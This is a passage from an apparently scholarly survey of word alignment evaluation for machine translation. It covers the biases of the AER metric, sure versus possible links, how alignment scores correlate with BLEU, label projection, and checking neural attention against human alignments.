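This explanation is plausible, but their two datasets also differ in language, subject matter and the amount of training text. In Och and Ney's experiments, the order changed even though the reference stayed the same. With little training text, their union contained too many wrong links, and it overtook the intersection only when they used the full German–English collection. When Bojar and Prokopová replaced Czech words with their dictionary forms, the intersection's recall rose from 58 to 75 per cent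 with no loss of precision, and the intersection went from slightly worse than the union to slightly better.

Scoring the same output in two ways gives clearer evidence. On the Hansards, Lambert and Castell's intersection had a slightly lower error rate than GIZA++ run only from English to French (9.1 against 9.4 per cent) when the possible links were optional. When they treated all the possible links as required and calculated the F-measure, the English-to-French run did better, with 0.46 against 0.40.

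They also tried weights like Melamed's, which keep long phrases from counting too much. With these weights, the union beat the intersection on the Hansards. In most of their other comparisons, weighting simply improved all the scores.

These differences influenced how people built aligners as well as how they ranked them. Lambert and Castell's method repaired phrases on which the two directions disagreed, and it needed a default for cases it could not repair. They chose the union for the Spanish–English dialogues and the intersection for the Hansards, because each had scored best on that corpus's reference. On the Hansards, their method reduced the error rate from 9.1 to 7.4 per cent, but it also lowered the F-measure against the sure links alone from 0.78 to 0.75.

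Och and Ney's advice also conflicted with their scores. They wrote that a translation system needs recall and would probably use the union, yet on the Hansards the union's error rate was more than twice the intersection's. They also tried a compromise, which started from the intersection and added a link from either direction if both its words were still unlinked or if it extended a neighbouring link. This had the lowest error rate of the three combinations on the German–English dialogues, at 4.7 per cent, but on the Hansards its error rate was 7.0 per cent, higher than the plain intersection's.

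### Words without links, and the 2003 contest

References also differ in how they treat a word with no counterpart. Some leave it unlinked, and others link it to an imaginary "no word", which is called a null link. Mihalcea and Pedersen scored every contest entry twice, once after removing null links from the entries and the reference, and once after adding a null link to any word that had no link. Och and Ney's annotators had not made null links, so the organisers added them to that reference too.

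Including null links changed the English–French ranking considerably. ProAlign, a University of Alberta system that used a grammatical analysis of the English, came first of 14 entries when null links were left out, with an error rate of 5.7 per cent, but ninth when they were included, with 33.7 per cent. Ralign, from the Université de Montréal, had an error rate of 18.5 per cent both times and moved from fifth place to first.

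ProAlign's links between words were the same in both evaluations, but it had left many words unlinked, and each of these now received a null link. The null links were often wrong, which cut ProAlign's precision from 96.5 to 56.0 per cent. Ralign's precision did not change, so it had apparently linked every word. Lambert and Castell note that null links can penalise the same mistake twice, as a false null link and as a missing real one. But without them, an aligner loses nothing by ignoring a word whose links are all merely possible. ProAlign might suit someone compiling a dictionary, and Ralign someone who needs complete alignments.

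The choice of formula also mattered. In the English–French evaluation without null links, Ralign had the highest F-measure when all possible links counted as required. It scored 0.51 and ProAlign scored 0.44, even though Ralign's alignment error rate was about three times ProAlign's.

Mihalcea and Pedersen also compared the two language pairs. The best error rate was 5.7 per cent for English–French and 28.9 per cent for Romanian–English. They attributed the gap to training data, since the teams had about 20 million words of English–French text and 1 million of Romanian–English, but they also warned that scores against the two sets of "probable" links (their term for possible links) were not directly comparable. The English–French set included every link that either annotator had marked, while the Romanian–English annotators had to reach agreement.

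The same warning should apply to the error rates, because AER uses the possible links to calculate precision. ProAlign, for example, had error rates of 5.7 per cent for English–French and 29.4 per cent for Romanian–English, a gap of about 24 points. Counting only the sure links in the English–French reference would have raised the English–French rate to 19.5 per cent and narrowed the gap to about 10 points.

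Even the smaller gap may not be entirely due to training data. Mihalcea and Pedersen considered the two sets of sure links comparable because both required two people to agree. In the English–French reference, however, one annotator's doubt could exclude a link from the sure set. The Romanian–English reference kept difficult links if the third annotator accepted them, and these are probably harder for software to find.

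### Why AER discourages doubtful links

Och and Ney wrote that AER was derived from the F-measure, and the two do agree when every link is sure. Goutte and colleagues rewrote the formula in a way that makes the difference easier to see:

1 − AER = (|A| × precision + |S| × recall) / (|A| + |S|)

This is an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, so high precision can make up for poor recall. The F-measure is a harmonic mean, which falls towards the lower of the two figures when they are far apart.

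Fraser and Marcu used two imaginary alignments of 100 links each to show that AER can fail to penalize an imbalance between precision and recall. The reference has 100 sure links. The first alignment contains 50 sure links and 50 wrong ones, so its precision and recall are both 0.50. The second contains 25 sure links, 50 merely possible links and 25 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.25. AER is 0.50 for both, but the F-measure, with precision and recall weighted equally, is 0.50 for the first and 0.375 for the second.

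The tie arises because AER counts a sure link twice in its numerator, once for precision and once for recall, and a merely possible link only once. An aligner can therefore swap one sure link and one wrong link for two merely possible links without changing its score. In Fraser and Marcu's example, the second alignment differs from the first by 25 such swaps.

It is also possible to work out when proposing another link improves the score. Let N stand for |A∩S| + |A∩P| and D for |A| + |S|, so that 1 − AER is N/D. Suppose a candidate link is at best merely possible, with probability p that the reference permits it. Proposing it adds 1 to D and, on average, p to N. The expected score is then (N + p)/(D + 1), which is higher than N/D only if

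p > 1 − AER

If the reference has only sure links, a correct link counts for both precision and recall and adds 2 to N. The expected score becomes (N + 2p)/(D + 1). Since N/D is now the balanced F-measure, the link is worth proposing if

p > F/2

An aligner that scores 0.9 should therefore propose a merely possible link only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of being permitted. If the reference had only sure links, a chance of more than 45 per cent would be enough. Suppose N is 18 and D is 20. A wrong link lowers the score from 0.900 to 0.857 in either case. A permitted link raises it to 0.952 if all reference links are sure, but only to 0.905 if the link is merely possible. For a merely possible link, the loss from being wrong is therefore nine times the gain from being right.

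The threshold also rises as the aligner improves. At a score of 0.5, a merely possible link needs a 50 per cent chance of being permitted, and at 0.95 it needs 95 per cent. With a sure-only reference, the threshold never exceeds 50 per cent. AER therefore discourages doubtful links most strongly among the best aligners, which researchers most want to compare.

Real candidate links may turn out to be sure, merely possible or wrong. If a link has probability p of being permitted and probability q of being sure, proposing it helps when p + q is greater than 1 − AER. Suppose an aligner's 1 − AER is 0.9. A link with a 60 per cent chance of being permitted and a 20 per cent chance of being sure is not worth proposing, because p + q is only 0.8. If the reference had only sure links, a candidate with a 60 per cent chance of being correct would have a p + q of 1.2, well above the threshold.

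Fraser and Marcu describe the bias as a way to get good scores by "simply guessing fewer alignment links". This works only up to a point, because omitting a sure link still worsens the score, and an aligner that proposed almost nothing would score badly. The best strategy is to propose the links that both annotators probably considered sure, and few others. On the Hansards, that means leaving out most of the links in the reference.

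In a later note, Fraser reports that systems designed to minimise AER do tend to propose very few links, and can reach error rates of around 5 per cent on the French–English reference. Fraser considered their alignments very poor for translation and probably for most other purposes.

Switching to the F-measure while keeping the possible links would only partly solve the problem. It would give Fraser and Marcu's two imaginary alignments different scores, but a merely possible link still cannot raise recall. Adding one can raise the F-measure only by raising precision, so its chance of being permitted must exceed roughly the aligner's current precision. For an aligner with a precision of 0.9, that is again about 90 per cent. Giving recall more weight reduces the penalty for a wrong guess but doesn't change the threshold.

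### Keeping or dropping possible links

Fraser and Marcu concluded that researchers should stop using AER and that new references should have only sure links, with Melamed's Blinker guidelines as a starting point. They realigned 110 of the Hansards sentences this way and made 2,292 links, or about 21 per sentence, compared with averages of 9 sure links and 40 possible links in Och and Ney's reference. The 110 sentences may not be typical in length, but the new reference clearly required many links that the old one had left optional. Fraser and Marcu preferred it mainly because scores against it correlated better with translation quality.

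In 2006 Vilar, Popović and Ney rejected this advice in *AER*. They aligned 508 German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament using both sure and possible links, because they found a sure-only reference too restrictive. They thought possible links better reflect how translators often express the same meaning in whatever way suits the target language, especially when the translators are not producing text for research.

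In one of their examples, from the German–English dialogues, a German question that begins *wie sieht es* and ends with *aus* is translated as *how about*. *Aus* is the detached part of the verb *aussehen*, and the reference marks its link to *about* as possible. An aligner can therefore link the whole German expression to *how about* or leave *aus* out, and neither choice counts as an error.

Holmqvist and Ahrenberg give a simpler example. The Swedish for *He gave me the book* is *Han gav boken till mig*, literally "He gave the-book to me". Swedish expresses *the* with an ending on *boken*, and *till* (to) has no counterpart in the English. Under the Blinker guidelines, annotators link *the* to *boken* and *till* to *me*, which makes six links in all. The guidelines for another English–Swedish collection leave both words unlinked, which makes four.

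Suppose an aligner follows one convention perfectly and a sure-only reference follows the other. The aligner's F-measure on this sentence is 0.80, whichever convention the reference follows, although a bilingual reader would find no mistake in its alignment. Making a sure-only reference means choosing one convention, and the score counts departures from it as errors. If the reference instead marks the two extra links as possible, both alignments have an error rate of zero.

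Possible links serve different purposes in the Swedish example and the French sentence about reaching a decision this week. The Swedish sentence has two optional links, and an aligner can include or omit either one without producing nonsense. In the French sentence, the possible links stand for two phrases that match only as wholes, so most selections from them are meaningless. Possible links are much easier to justify when they record a few real alternatives than when they fill in large blocks.

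Vilar and colleagues also defended AER as an adequate measure of alignment quality, though they agreed that it was a poor guide to translation quality. They wrote that someone looking at alignments can see that those with lower error rates are generally better. They did not report a test of this, and Lambert and Castell's two alignments are a clear exception. Their claim may still be true on average, particularly among aligners that propose similar numbers of links.

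The disagreement is partly about what a reference is for. Possible links may describe more accurately what translators did but also make the score easier to exploit. Even Fraser and Marcu thought that references that already had both sure and possible links would give only slightly worse results if researchers replaced AER with a suitably weighted F-measure.

Holmqvist and Ahrenberg tried a compromise based on the guidelines for the English–Spanish reference from Barcelona, which were meant to produce a large proportion of sure links. They marked a link as sure if the two words matched in both meaning and grammatical role, and as possible if they matched in only one of these, if the match was uncertain, or if a word could be linked to many others. For instance, they marked the link between *worst* and *större* (larger) as possible, because the words correspond in one sentence about accidents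 but would be poor translations of each other elsewhere. In their reference, 73 per cent of the links between words were sure, compared with 23 per cent for the Hansards.

They then used this reference to score the union, the intersection and two intermediate combinations from GIZA++, trained on about 700,000 sentence pairs. F-measure, with all reference links counting equally, and AER both ranked the same intermediate combination first. But the intersection came last by F-measure, at 0.75 against 0.81 for the best, and second by AER, with an error rate of 12.9 per cent against 12.6. Having fewer possible links reduces the number of cases in which AER rewards caution, but the threshold for each possible link still depends on the aligner's score. The only way to find out which measure had ranked the intersection correctly for translation was to build translation systems from all four alignments.

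## Experiments on whether better alignment scores give better translations

From 2003 onwards, several research groups each trained one translation system on different alignments of the same text, then compared the translations, usually by BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100. Lopez and Resnik collected some early results in *Word-Based Alignment, Phrase-Based Translation*, and most were disappointing. On Arabic–English text, Ittycheriah and Roukos cut the alignment error rate from 23.7 to 12.2 per cent, and BLEU rose by between 0.9 and 2.0 points, depending on the test set. On the Hansards, Callison-Burch and colleagues lowered the error rate by 3 points, and BLEU rose by 0.2 points.

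### From links to phrase pairs

The phrases in a phrase-based system are short runs of consecutive words, whether or not they are grammatical units. A French phrase and an English phrase form a pair if at least one link connects them and no word in either is linked to a word outside the other.

If three links align *je vois Paul* with *I see Paul* word by word, the rule gives six phrase pairs: the three word pairs, *je vois* with *I see*, *vois Paul* with *see Paul*, and the whole sentence pair.

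If the aligner misses the link between *vois* and *see*, both words are left unaligned, so the system can add either one to a neighbouring phrase or leave it out. The system now has nine phrase pairs. It has lost *vois* with *see*, kept the other five, and gained four doubtful ones, such as *je* with *I see*. If the aligner instead finds all three correct links but adds a wrong one between *je* and the English *Paul*, any phrase pair that includes *je* must also include *I*, *Paul* and everything between them. Only two pairs remain, *vois* with *see* and the whole sentence.

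AER is higher for the missing link (0.20) than for the wrong link (0.14). In *Going Beyond AER*, Ayan and Dorr (2006) proposed the consistent phrase error rate, which compares phrase pairs instead of links. It is one minus the balanced F-measure, where precision is the share of the aligner's phrase pairs that the human alignment also gives, and recall is the share of the human alignment's phrase pairs that the aligner also gives. For the missing link, precision is 5/9 and recall is 5/6, so the phrase error rate is 0.33. For the wrong link, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/6, so it is 0.50.

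A correct link can do the same damage as a wrong one. Vilar and colleagues give the example of a German question that begins with *wie sieht es* and ends with *aus*, translated as *how about sometime in the morning on Tuesday the sixth?* Storing *wie sieht es* with *how about* would be useful, but *aus* is linked to *about*, so any pair that includes *about* must extend as far as *aus*. The system can store only the whole question, with or without its question mark, and those exact words are unlikely to occur again. Deleting the link lets the system store the short pair.

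Lopez and Resnik point out two other ways that links affect the system. Bad phrase pairs distort the probabilities of the good ones, and most systems use the word links inside each pair to estimate how reliable the pair is.

### One translation system, many alignments

Fraser and Marcu needed alignments of many different qualities for the same text. GIZA++ makes better alignments when it has more text to learn from. To get worse alignments, they cut their French–English text into as many as 16 pieces and aligned each piece separately. To get better ones, they gave GIZA++ up to eight times as much text and then discarded the extra. At each quality level, they combined the alignments from the two directions by union, by intersection and by Och and Ney's compromise between them. They then trained the same translation system on each combined alignment.

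They measured the relationship with the squared correlation, r², which is the share of the variation in BLEU explained by a straight line fitted to the alignment scores. An r² of 0 means the line doesn't help predict BLEU, and an r² of 1 means it predicts BLEU exactly.

| Training text (English words) | Reference | Score | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 8.4 million | original, sure and possible | AER | 0.16 |
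| French, 8.4 million | original, sure and possible | F-measure, α = 0.5 | 0.20 |
| French, 8.4 million | original, sure and possible | F-measure, α = 0.1 | 0.80 |
| French, 8.4 million | 110 sentences, sure only | F-measure, α = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| French, 8.4 million | 110 sentences, sure only | F-measure, α = 0.4 | 0.85 |
| French, 67.4 million | original, sure and possible | F-measure, α = 0.2 | 0.62 |
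| French, 67.4 million | 110 sentences, sure only | F-measure, α = 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Arabic, 12.4 million | 100 sentences, sure only | F-measure, α = 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Arabic, 99.3 million | 100 sentences, sure only | F-measure, α = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Romanian, 1.0 million | 148 sentences, sure only | F-measure, α = 0.2 | 0.94 |

AER correlated poorly with translation quality, as we would expect from its bias towards precision. Removing the possible links helped a lot, raising r² for the balanced F-measure from 0.20 to 0.67. Changing the weight α to 0.1 helped even more, raising r² to 0.80 with the original reference, almost as high as the new reference's highest value. On the larger French text, the two references gave nearly the same results. This is strong evidence for giving recall more weight, and much weaker evidence that new references should have only sure links.

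Fraser and Marcu tried nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the highest r². They then reported r² for the same alignments, so the figures show how well the score can be fitted to known results, which is easier than predicting new ones. Choosing from nine values probably did not inflate r² much, and the best α was the same or nearly the same for the smaller and larger texts in each language. But the best α ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 across languages and references, so someone starting on a new language would not know which value to use. Davis, Xie and Small objected in *All Links are not the Same* that tuning α amounts to using a different metric in each setting.

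Fraser and Marcu acknowledged a partial failure on the large French text, where more than a third of the variation in BLEU remained unexplained. They suspected hidden factors in their translation system, which they had tested for much longer on Arabic than on French.

Davis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 French–English systems and their own score, which, like Melamed's weights, gives every word equal influence. Its r² was 0.88 without tuning α, compared with 0.71 for the balanced F-measure. For Romanian, the figures were 0.87 and 0.73.

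AER had an r² of 0.72 on Davis and colleagues' French data, far above the 0.16 in the earlier study. When they deleted the null links from the alignments, r² rose to 0.87 for AER and fell to 0.81 for their own score. When they added a null link to every word that had no link, r² fell to 0.08 for AER and 0.19 for their own score. Their translation system ignored null links, so neither change affected the BLEU scores. The same 30 systems could therefore have supported the claim that AER predicts translation quality very well or that it hardly predicts it, depending on how null links were handled.

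Both studies also found that the scores predicted translation quality better when the two directions were combined in the same way for every alignment. In Davis and colleagues' experiment, r² was then between about 0.80 and 0.95 for all the scores. The scores are less reliable mainly when they are used to compare alignments that have many links with alignments that have few.

### Worse alignments, better translations

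Vilar and colleagues made alignments less accurate to see whether translations would improve. They used about 750,000 German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament and two kinds of translation system.

For a phrase-based system, they deleted links that were more than three words out of line with the links of neighbouring words, such as the one between *aus* and *about*. This crude rule also deleted the link between the two question marks in that sentence. Their other system translates with tuples, each of which matches one source word with a run of target words or with nothing. It needs every target word to have exactly one link and the links to run in the same order in both languages. To meet these requirements, they reordered the German words and adjusted the links.

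| Alignment | Error rate | BLEU, phrase system | BLEU, tuple system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.8% | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Adapted for phrases | 24.2% | 24.8 | 14.8 |
| Adapted for tuples | 26.4% | 24.5 | 19.4 |

Each adapted alignment gave the best BLEU score in the system it was made for and a lower score than the standard alignment in the other system. Yet both had higher error rates than the standard alignment and lower F-measures, at 71.8 and 73.6 per cent compared with 77.5. Giving recall more weight would not have lifted the F-measure of the phrase system's alignment above the standard one's, because that alignment was made by deleting links, which can never raise recall.

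The phrase system provides weak evidence, because its gain of 0.2 points is very small and three other measures of translation quality became slightly worse. Vilar and colleagues attribute these declines mainly to tuning their systems for BLEU. On those three measures, the phrase system did best with the alignment made for tuples, again by small margins. The tuple system provides better evidence, because it gained 1.2 points and also improved on two of the three other measures.

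Their examples do show the phrase change working as intended. One German sentence splits its future tense between *wird*, near the beginning, and *geben*, at the end. The standard system translated it as "It is a chapter", while the adapted system gave the correct "It will be a whole chapter".

Vilar and colleagues, who defended AER, attributed the problem to a mismatch between the model that finds the links and the model that learns from them. A translation system can handle structures badly if it was not designed for them, even when they are correct. They suggested that better alignments might lead directly to better translations if translation models were perfect. They hoped systems would eventually learn links and translations together, as Brown and colleagues' original models did.

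This explanation is compatible with Fraser and Marcu's results. It makes little difference to someone building a translation system whether the score or the model is at fault. Vilar and colleagues concluded that alignment research aimed at translation should always report translation results.

### Precision or recall

All of Fraser and Marcu's best weights favoured recall. Ayan and Dorr came to the opposite conclusion. They compared five alignments of Chinese–English and Arabic–English text. Three combined the two directions of GIZA++ by simple rules: the union, the intersection and a compromise called grow-diag-final, which keeps most of the union's links. The other two came from software trained on hand-aligned sentences to combine several alignments.

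| Alignment | Precision, Chinese | Recall, Chinese | Error rate, Chinese | BLEU, Chinese | BLEU, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 58.3% | 84.5% | 31.6% | 23.3 | 43.5 |
| Grow-diag-final | 61.9% | 82.6% | 29.7% | 24.5 | 45.8 |
| Intersection | 94.8% | 53.6% | 31.2% | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| Trained, two inputs | 87.0% | 74.6% | 19.5% | 26.0 | 46.1 |
| Trained, four inputs | 87.8% | 80.5% | 15.9% | 26.1 | 46.7 |

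The union came last in both languages, and the two trained alignments, which Ayan and Dorr classed as precision-oriented, came first. But the best of these had a recall of 80.5 per cent, only 4 points below the union's, so it may have won because it was a better alignment overall. Comparing the intersection with grow-diag-final is a fairer test of precision against recall. The intersection won narrowly for Chinese but lost by almost 2 points for Arabic.

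Ayan and Dorr attribute the advantage of more precise alignments to the number of phrase pairs they produce. Unlinked words let the system draw phrase boundaries in many places. For the Chinese test text, the intersection gave about 3.5 million usable pairs, compared with 122,000 for the union. Two-word Chinese phrases from the intersection's table covered 76 per cent of the test text, compared with 60 per cent for the union's.

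Ayan and Dorr's phrase-based score was only a modest improvement on AER. In an experiment with phrases of up to three words, it ranked all five Chinese alignments in the same order as BLEU, while AER reversed the intersection and grow-diag-final alignments. For Arabic, both scores reversed that pair. They concluded that it was infeasible to find a direct correlation between either score and BLEU. Vilar and colleagues also expected the phrase-based score to work poorly for systems that do not use phrases.

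In their most revealing experiment, Ayan and Dorr changed the rule for extracting phrases but kept the alignments the same. The usual rule produces what they call loose phrases, which can begin or end with unlinked words. A stricter rule produces only tight phrases, where the first and last words on each side must be linked to words within the phrase pair. In the *je vois Paul* example with the missing link, the stricter rule would keep only three of the nine phrase pairs.

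With loose phrases, the best trained alignment beat grow-diag-final by 26.1 to 24.5 for Chinese and by 46.7 to 45.8 for Arabic. With tight phrases, it lost by 22.7 to 23.2 for Chinese and by 40.1 to 43.7 for Arabic. The links, reference and error rates were the same in both cases. A score calculated only from an alignment and a reference would therefore rank the two alignments in the same order for loose and tight phrases, so its ranking could not match the translation results in both cases.

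A smaller change had a similar effect. The translation software ignored unlinked words when it estimated how reliable a phrase pair was. When Ayan and Dorr corrected this, BLEU for the best trained Chinese alignment rose from 23.9 to 25.4 with phrases of up to three words. It rose by only 0.1 for the union, which leaves few words unlinked. Before the correction, the trained alignment with the lowest error rate had a slightly lower BLEU score than the other trained alignment.

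The amount of training text may explain some of the conflict over precision and recall. Lambert, Petitrenaud and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical Analysis of Alignment Characteristics for Phrase-based Machine Translation*, compared ten alignments on each of several tasks. On their full Spanish–English corpus of 34.6 million words, the union beat the intersection by 1.1 BLEU points. The lead shrank to 0.4 with 100,000 sentence pairs and 0.2 with 20,000. On a small collection of Chinese–English travel phrases, the intersection won by 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the test set. A sparse alignment like the intersection lets a system extract more phrase pairs, which helps when there is little text. With plenty of text, the system will probably find the phrases it needs even from a dense alignment.

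The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. Ayan and Dorr used much less than Fraser and Marcu used for French and Arabic, but Fraser and Marcu's Romanian text was smaller than either of Ayan and Dorr's collections, and recall still mattered more there. Lambert and colleagues measured many other properties of alignments, including how many links cross and how many words have no link, and none had a significant correlation with BLEU on every task.

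### How much alignment errors cost

BLEU could correlate perfectly with an alignment score and still rise very little as alignments improve. Lopez and Resnik measured the size of the effect on about a million Chinese–English sentence pairs. They cut the text into 10, 100 or 1,000 pieces and aligned each piece separately, much as Fraser and Marcu had done. But they used only one way of combining the two alignment directions, so their alignments had similar numbers of links, and precision and recall fell together. This avoided the argument over whether precision or recall matters more.

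Cutting the text into 1,000 pieces raised the alignment error rate from 22.6 to 38.6 per cent and lowered BLEU from 28.0 to 25.9. The more realistic increase, from 22.6 to 27.7 per cent, lowered BLEU by 0.3 points. Lopez and Resnik note that the best aligners of the time often differed by much less than this.

They also looked at the 1,000 translations that the system rated highest for each sentence, and used human translations to pick out a set with a very high BLEU score. That score was 40.6 with the best alignment and 37.4 with the worst. Even with the worst alignment, therefore, the candidates included much better translations than the ones the system chose, and the main difficulty was choosing among them.

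To help with that choice, Lopez and Resnik added a measure of how well all the words in the two sentences match, calculated without any alignment. The gap between the best and worst alignments fell from 2.1 to 1.2 points on the test text, though it barely changed on the text used to tune the system. They concluded that work on other parts of the system might be more useful than improving alignments. Och and Ney had held that translation quality depends directly on alignment quality. Better alignments did give better translations in this experiment, but Och and Ney overstated the size of the effect.

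### The same links for two jobs

Translation systems can also use alignments to learn about word order. German often puts verbs at the end of a clause, so a system may do better if it moves the German words into English order before translating. It can learn reordering rules from alignment links that cross. Stymne, Tiedemann and Nivre (2014), in *Estimating Word Alignment Quality for SMT Reordering Tasks*, tested whether the best alignments for extracting phrases were also the best for learning to reorder. They aligned about 2 million German–English sentence pairs in 25 different ways.

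For extracting phrases, BLEU correlated best with an F-measure that favoured recall (α = 0.3). The correlation was 0.72, or about 0.52 when squared. For two methods of reordering, the best F-measures favoured precision (α = 0.6 and 0.8). The most accurate intersection gave a BLEU score of 19.3 when used to extract phrases, against 20.9 for the best alignments. When it was used only to learn reordering rules, with phrases taken from another alignment, it gave the highest score, 21.8. Several other alignments scored within 0.2 points of that, so the overall pattern is better evidence than this one result.

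Stymne and colleagues explain the difference by what each task requires. A system can learn good reordering rules from only some of the crossing links, as long as those links are reliable. Extracting phrases from a large text seems to require a more complete set of links. With a smaller training text, the best α for phrases moved to 0.5, which fits Lambert and colleagues' findings about size. Reordering still favoured precision.

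Both jobs were part of the same translation system, with the same reference and language pair, so it makes little sense to ask whether precision-heavy or recall-heavy scores are valid in general. A score is valid for a particular use, and each new use needs its own evidence. Fraser and Marcu recommended that contest organisers first pick a task and then calculate α for it, and they said that other tasks would need similar studies.

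### What alignments are for now

Neural translation needs no table of phrases, so it removed the main use for which researchers had tuned alignment scores. *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) calls label projection the "key remaining application" of word aligners. Label projection means copying labels from a text to its translation. For example, if a model can find the names of people and places in English but not in Hausa, software can translate a Hausa sentence into English, have the model label the names, and use an alignment to copy the labels back to the Hausa words.

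*Novel Benchmark for NER in the Wastewater and Stormwater Domain* (2025) describes using two neural aligners to project labels onto Italian texts about wastewater and stormwater. Researchers also project labels onto medical texts. *Cross-Lingual Clinical Annotation Projection as Constrained Text Generation* (2026) treats word alignment as one of several methods for doing this, and warns that the older statistical approaches are less reliable when a translation paraphrases or reorders the original.

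Label projection and phrase extraction depend on different links. In *The Devil Is in the Word Alignment Details*, Ebing and Glavaš (2025) use a method that finds the first and last words linked to a labelled phrase and labels everything between them. A missing link in the middle of a long name therefore does no harm, but a wrong link from part of the name to a distant word spreads the label across everything in between. Links between articles or prepositions usually don't matter. Fraser and Marcu's weights reflect how missing and wrong links affected a phrase table, so there is no reason to expect them to suit this method.

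Ebing and colleagues also found that an aligner with a lower AER can be worse at projecting labels. Their aligner, TransAlign, had a higher AER than the earlier AccAlign for both English–Chinese (18.8 against 16.2 per cent) and English–German (17.7 against 16.4). Yet when they used both to project labels for details such as dates and places in short requests, TransAlign was better by 2.5 points for German and about 0.4 for Chinese. The German difference is substantial, but the Chinese one is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

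They attribute the mismatch to words such as articles and prepositions, which AER counts like any others but which rarely need labels. Leaving these words out of the scoring put TransAlign just ahead for Chinese, at 10.6 against 10.7 per cent. For German it narrowed the gap, but TransAlign was still behind, at 11.8 against 11.6 per cent. These words probably explain much of the mismatch, but not all of TransAlign's lead in German. The German reference was the set of 508 sentences that Vilar and colleagues had made for their experiments on translation.

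As with phrase extraction, the steps around the aligner can matter more than the aligner. Ebing and Glavaš raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average with a rule that stops one-word labels from spreading. Splitting the English translations into words with a tokenizer, instead of at spaces, added up to another 12.6 points. Replacing a popular aligner with a better one, neither trained on hand-made links, added 5.0 points.

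AER sometimes improves along with usefulness. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) aligns whole documents instead of single sentences. Its main method lowered the average error rate from 0.412 to 0.326, measured partly against the references from the 2003 contest. The method also got better at finding words that a translation had omitted. Its score on this task for English–German documents rose from 0.831 to 0.867, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this second test used the similarity scores from which the method derives its links, not the links themselves, so it is better evidence for the method than for AER. Finding a suitable α for label projection would require repeating Fraser and Marcu's experiment with the accuracy of the projected labels in place of BLEU.

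## Human alignments used to judge explanations of neural translators

Neural translation also gave alignment references a use their makers had not planned. A network does not show which source words led it to a translation, so researchers tried to infer these words from its attention weights, and later with other attribution methods. Hand-aligned sentences already existed and could be used to check these inferences. Between 2015 and about 2021, several groups graded explanations of translation networks by their alignment error rate.

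### Turning attention into links

Attention gives every source word some weight, but AER is computed from links that are either present or absent. The usual conversion links each target word to the source word with the highest weight. Suppose a network is translating *Wir glauben nicht.* (We do not believe.) and, as it produces *believe*, the weights are 0.2 on *Wir*, 0.5 on *glauben*, 0.1 on *nicht* and 0.2 on the full stop. The conversion links *believe* to *glauben* and discards the other weights. Every target word gets exactly one link this way, even if it has no counterpart in the source sentence.

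The network's own translation will usually differ from the human reference translation, so the human links do not apply to it. Researchers therefore use forced decoding. The network computes probabilities for the next word as usual, but the researchers then add the next word of the human translation, even if the network gave another word a higher probability. Every weight then belongs to a word that annotators aligned, but the network would never have produced some of those words itself.

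Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) wrote in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* that nobody had yet assessed a network's alignments as a whole. They used forced decoding to measure alignment error rate (AER) on 508 English–German sentences that Vilar and colleagues had aligned. A network that could attend to the whole source sentence had an AER of 0.39, and two that attended only to a small window of words had 0.34 and 0.36. The Berkeley Aligner, a conventional tool, had 0.32. A combination of eight networks also had an AER of 0.34, although its BLEU score was 23.0, compared with 20.4 for the single network with the same AER. Luong and colleagues took this as another sign that AER and translation quality are not closely related.

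The attention of other networks looked much less like an alignment. Koehn and Knowles compared attention with the links that an automatic aligner found between source sentences and the networks' own translations. In five of six translation directions, the most heavily weighted word matched the aligner's link between 72 and 78 per cent of the time. From German into English, it matched only 14.9 per cent of the time, and in one example every link was off by one position. The translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, quotes their conclusion that attention "may in fact dramatically diverge" from word alignment.

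Alignments can easily end up shifted by one position because it is unclear which target word a set of attention weights belongs to. When the network computes the weights, it has just received the previous target word and is about to predict the next one. Luong and colleagues assigned the weights to the next word for one type of attention and to the previous word for the others. Li's tutorial describes a later method that assigned them to the previous word and had an error rate of 17.9 per cent on German–English, compared with 32.6 per cent for a simple average of the attention in a network's best layer.

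Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, point out that the improved method matches source words to a word the network already has. Its alignments therefore have a lower error rate but explain less about which source words influenced the network's output.

### An added layer and a different attribution method

Transformers, which soon became standard, made attention harder to interpret because they have several layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) averaged all of these weights in a German–English Transformer. The error rates were 66.5 and 57.0 per cent in the two translation directions, and 50.9 per cent after they combined the directions. In the sentence they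 examined closely, most of the attention went to the final full stop.

They then added another attention layer on top of the trained network. This layer had to predict the next word using only a weighted mix of information about the source words, which encouraged it to put weight on relevant words. The combined error rate fell to 27.1 per cent. When they also adjusted the weights for each sentence to make the correct target word more probable, it fell to 21.2 per cent, about the same as GIZA++ at 21.4 per cent. On English–French their best result was 10.0 per cent, much worse than GIZA++ at 5.9 per cent. They attributed this mainly to the many possible links in that reference, which favoured GIZA++ because it proposed fewer links than their method (20,200 compared with 26,430).

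The added layer is useful for making alignments, but it does not explain the translations. Zenkel and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed while they trained the layer, and they ignored its predictions when translating, so deleting it would leave every translation unchanged. Its low error rate shows that the network's internal activity contains enough information to recover word correspondences, but not that the network uses them to translate.

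Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, raised a more basic objection to attention. A network computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word of the translation. If it could choose either of two words that correspond to different source words, the weights would be the same for both, so they could not identify the right source word for each.

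Their alternative starts from the probability of the chosen word. A network represents each source word s as a list of numbers, W, called an embedding. The gradient shows how much the probability p of the target word t would change if each of these numbers changed slightly. They multiplied each part of the gradient by the matching part of the embedding and added up the results:

score(s, t) = ∂p(t)/∂W · W

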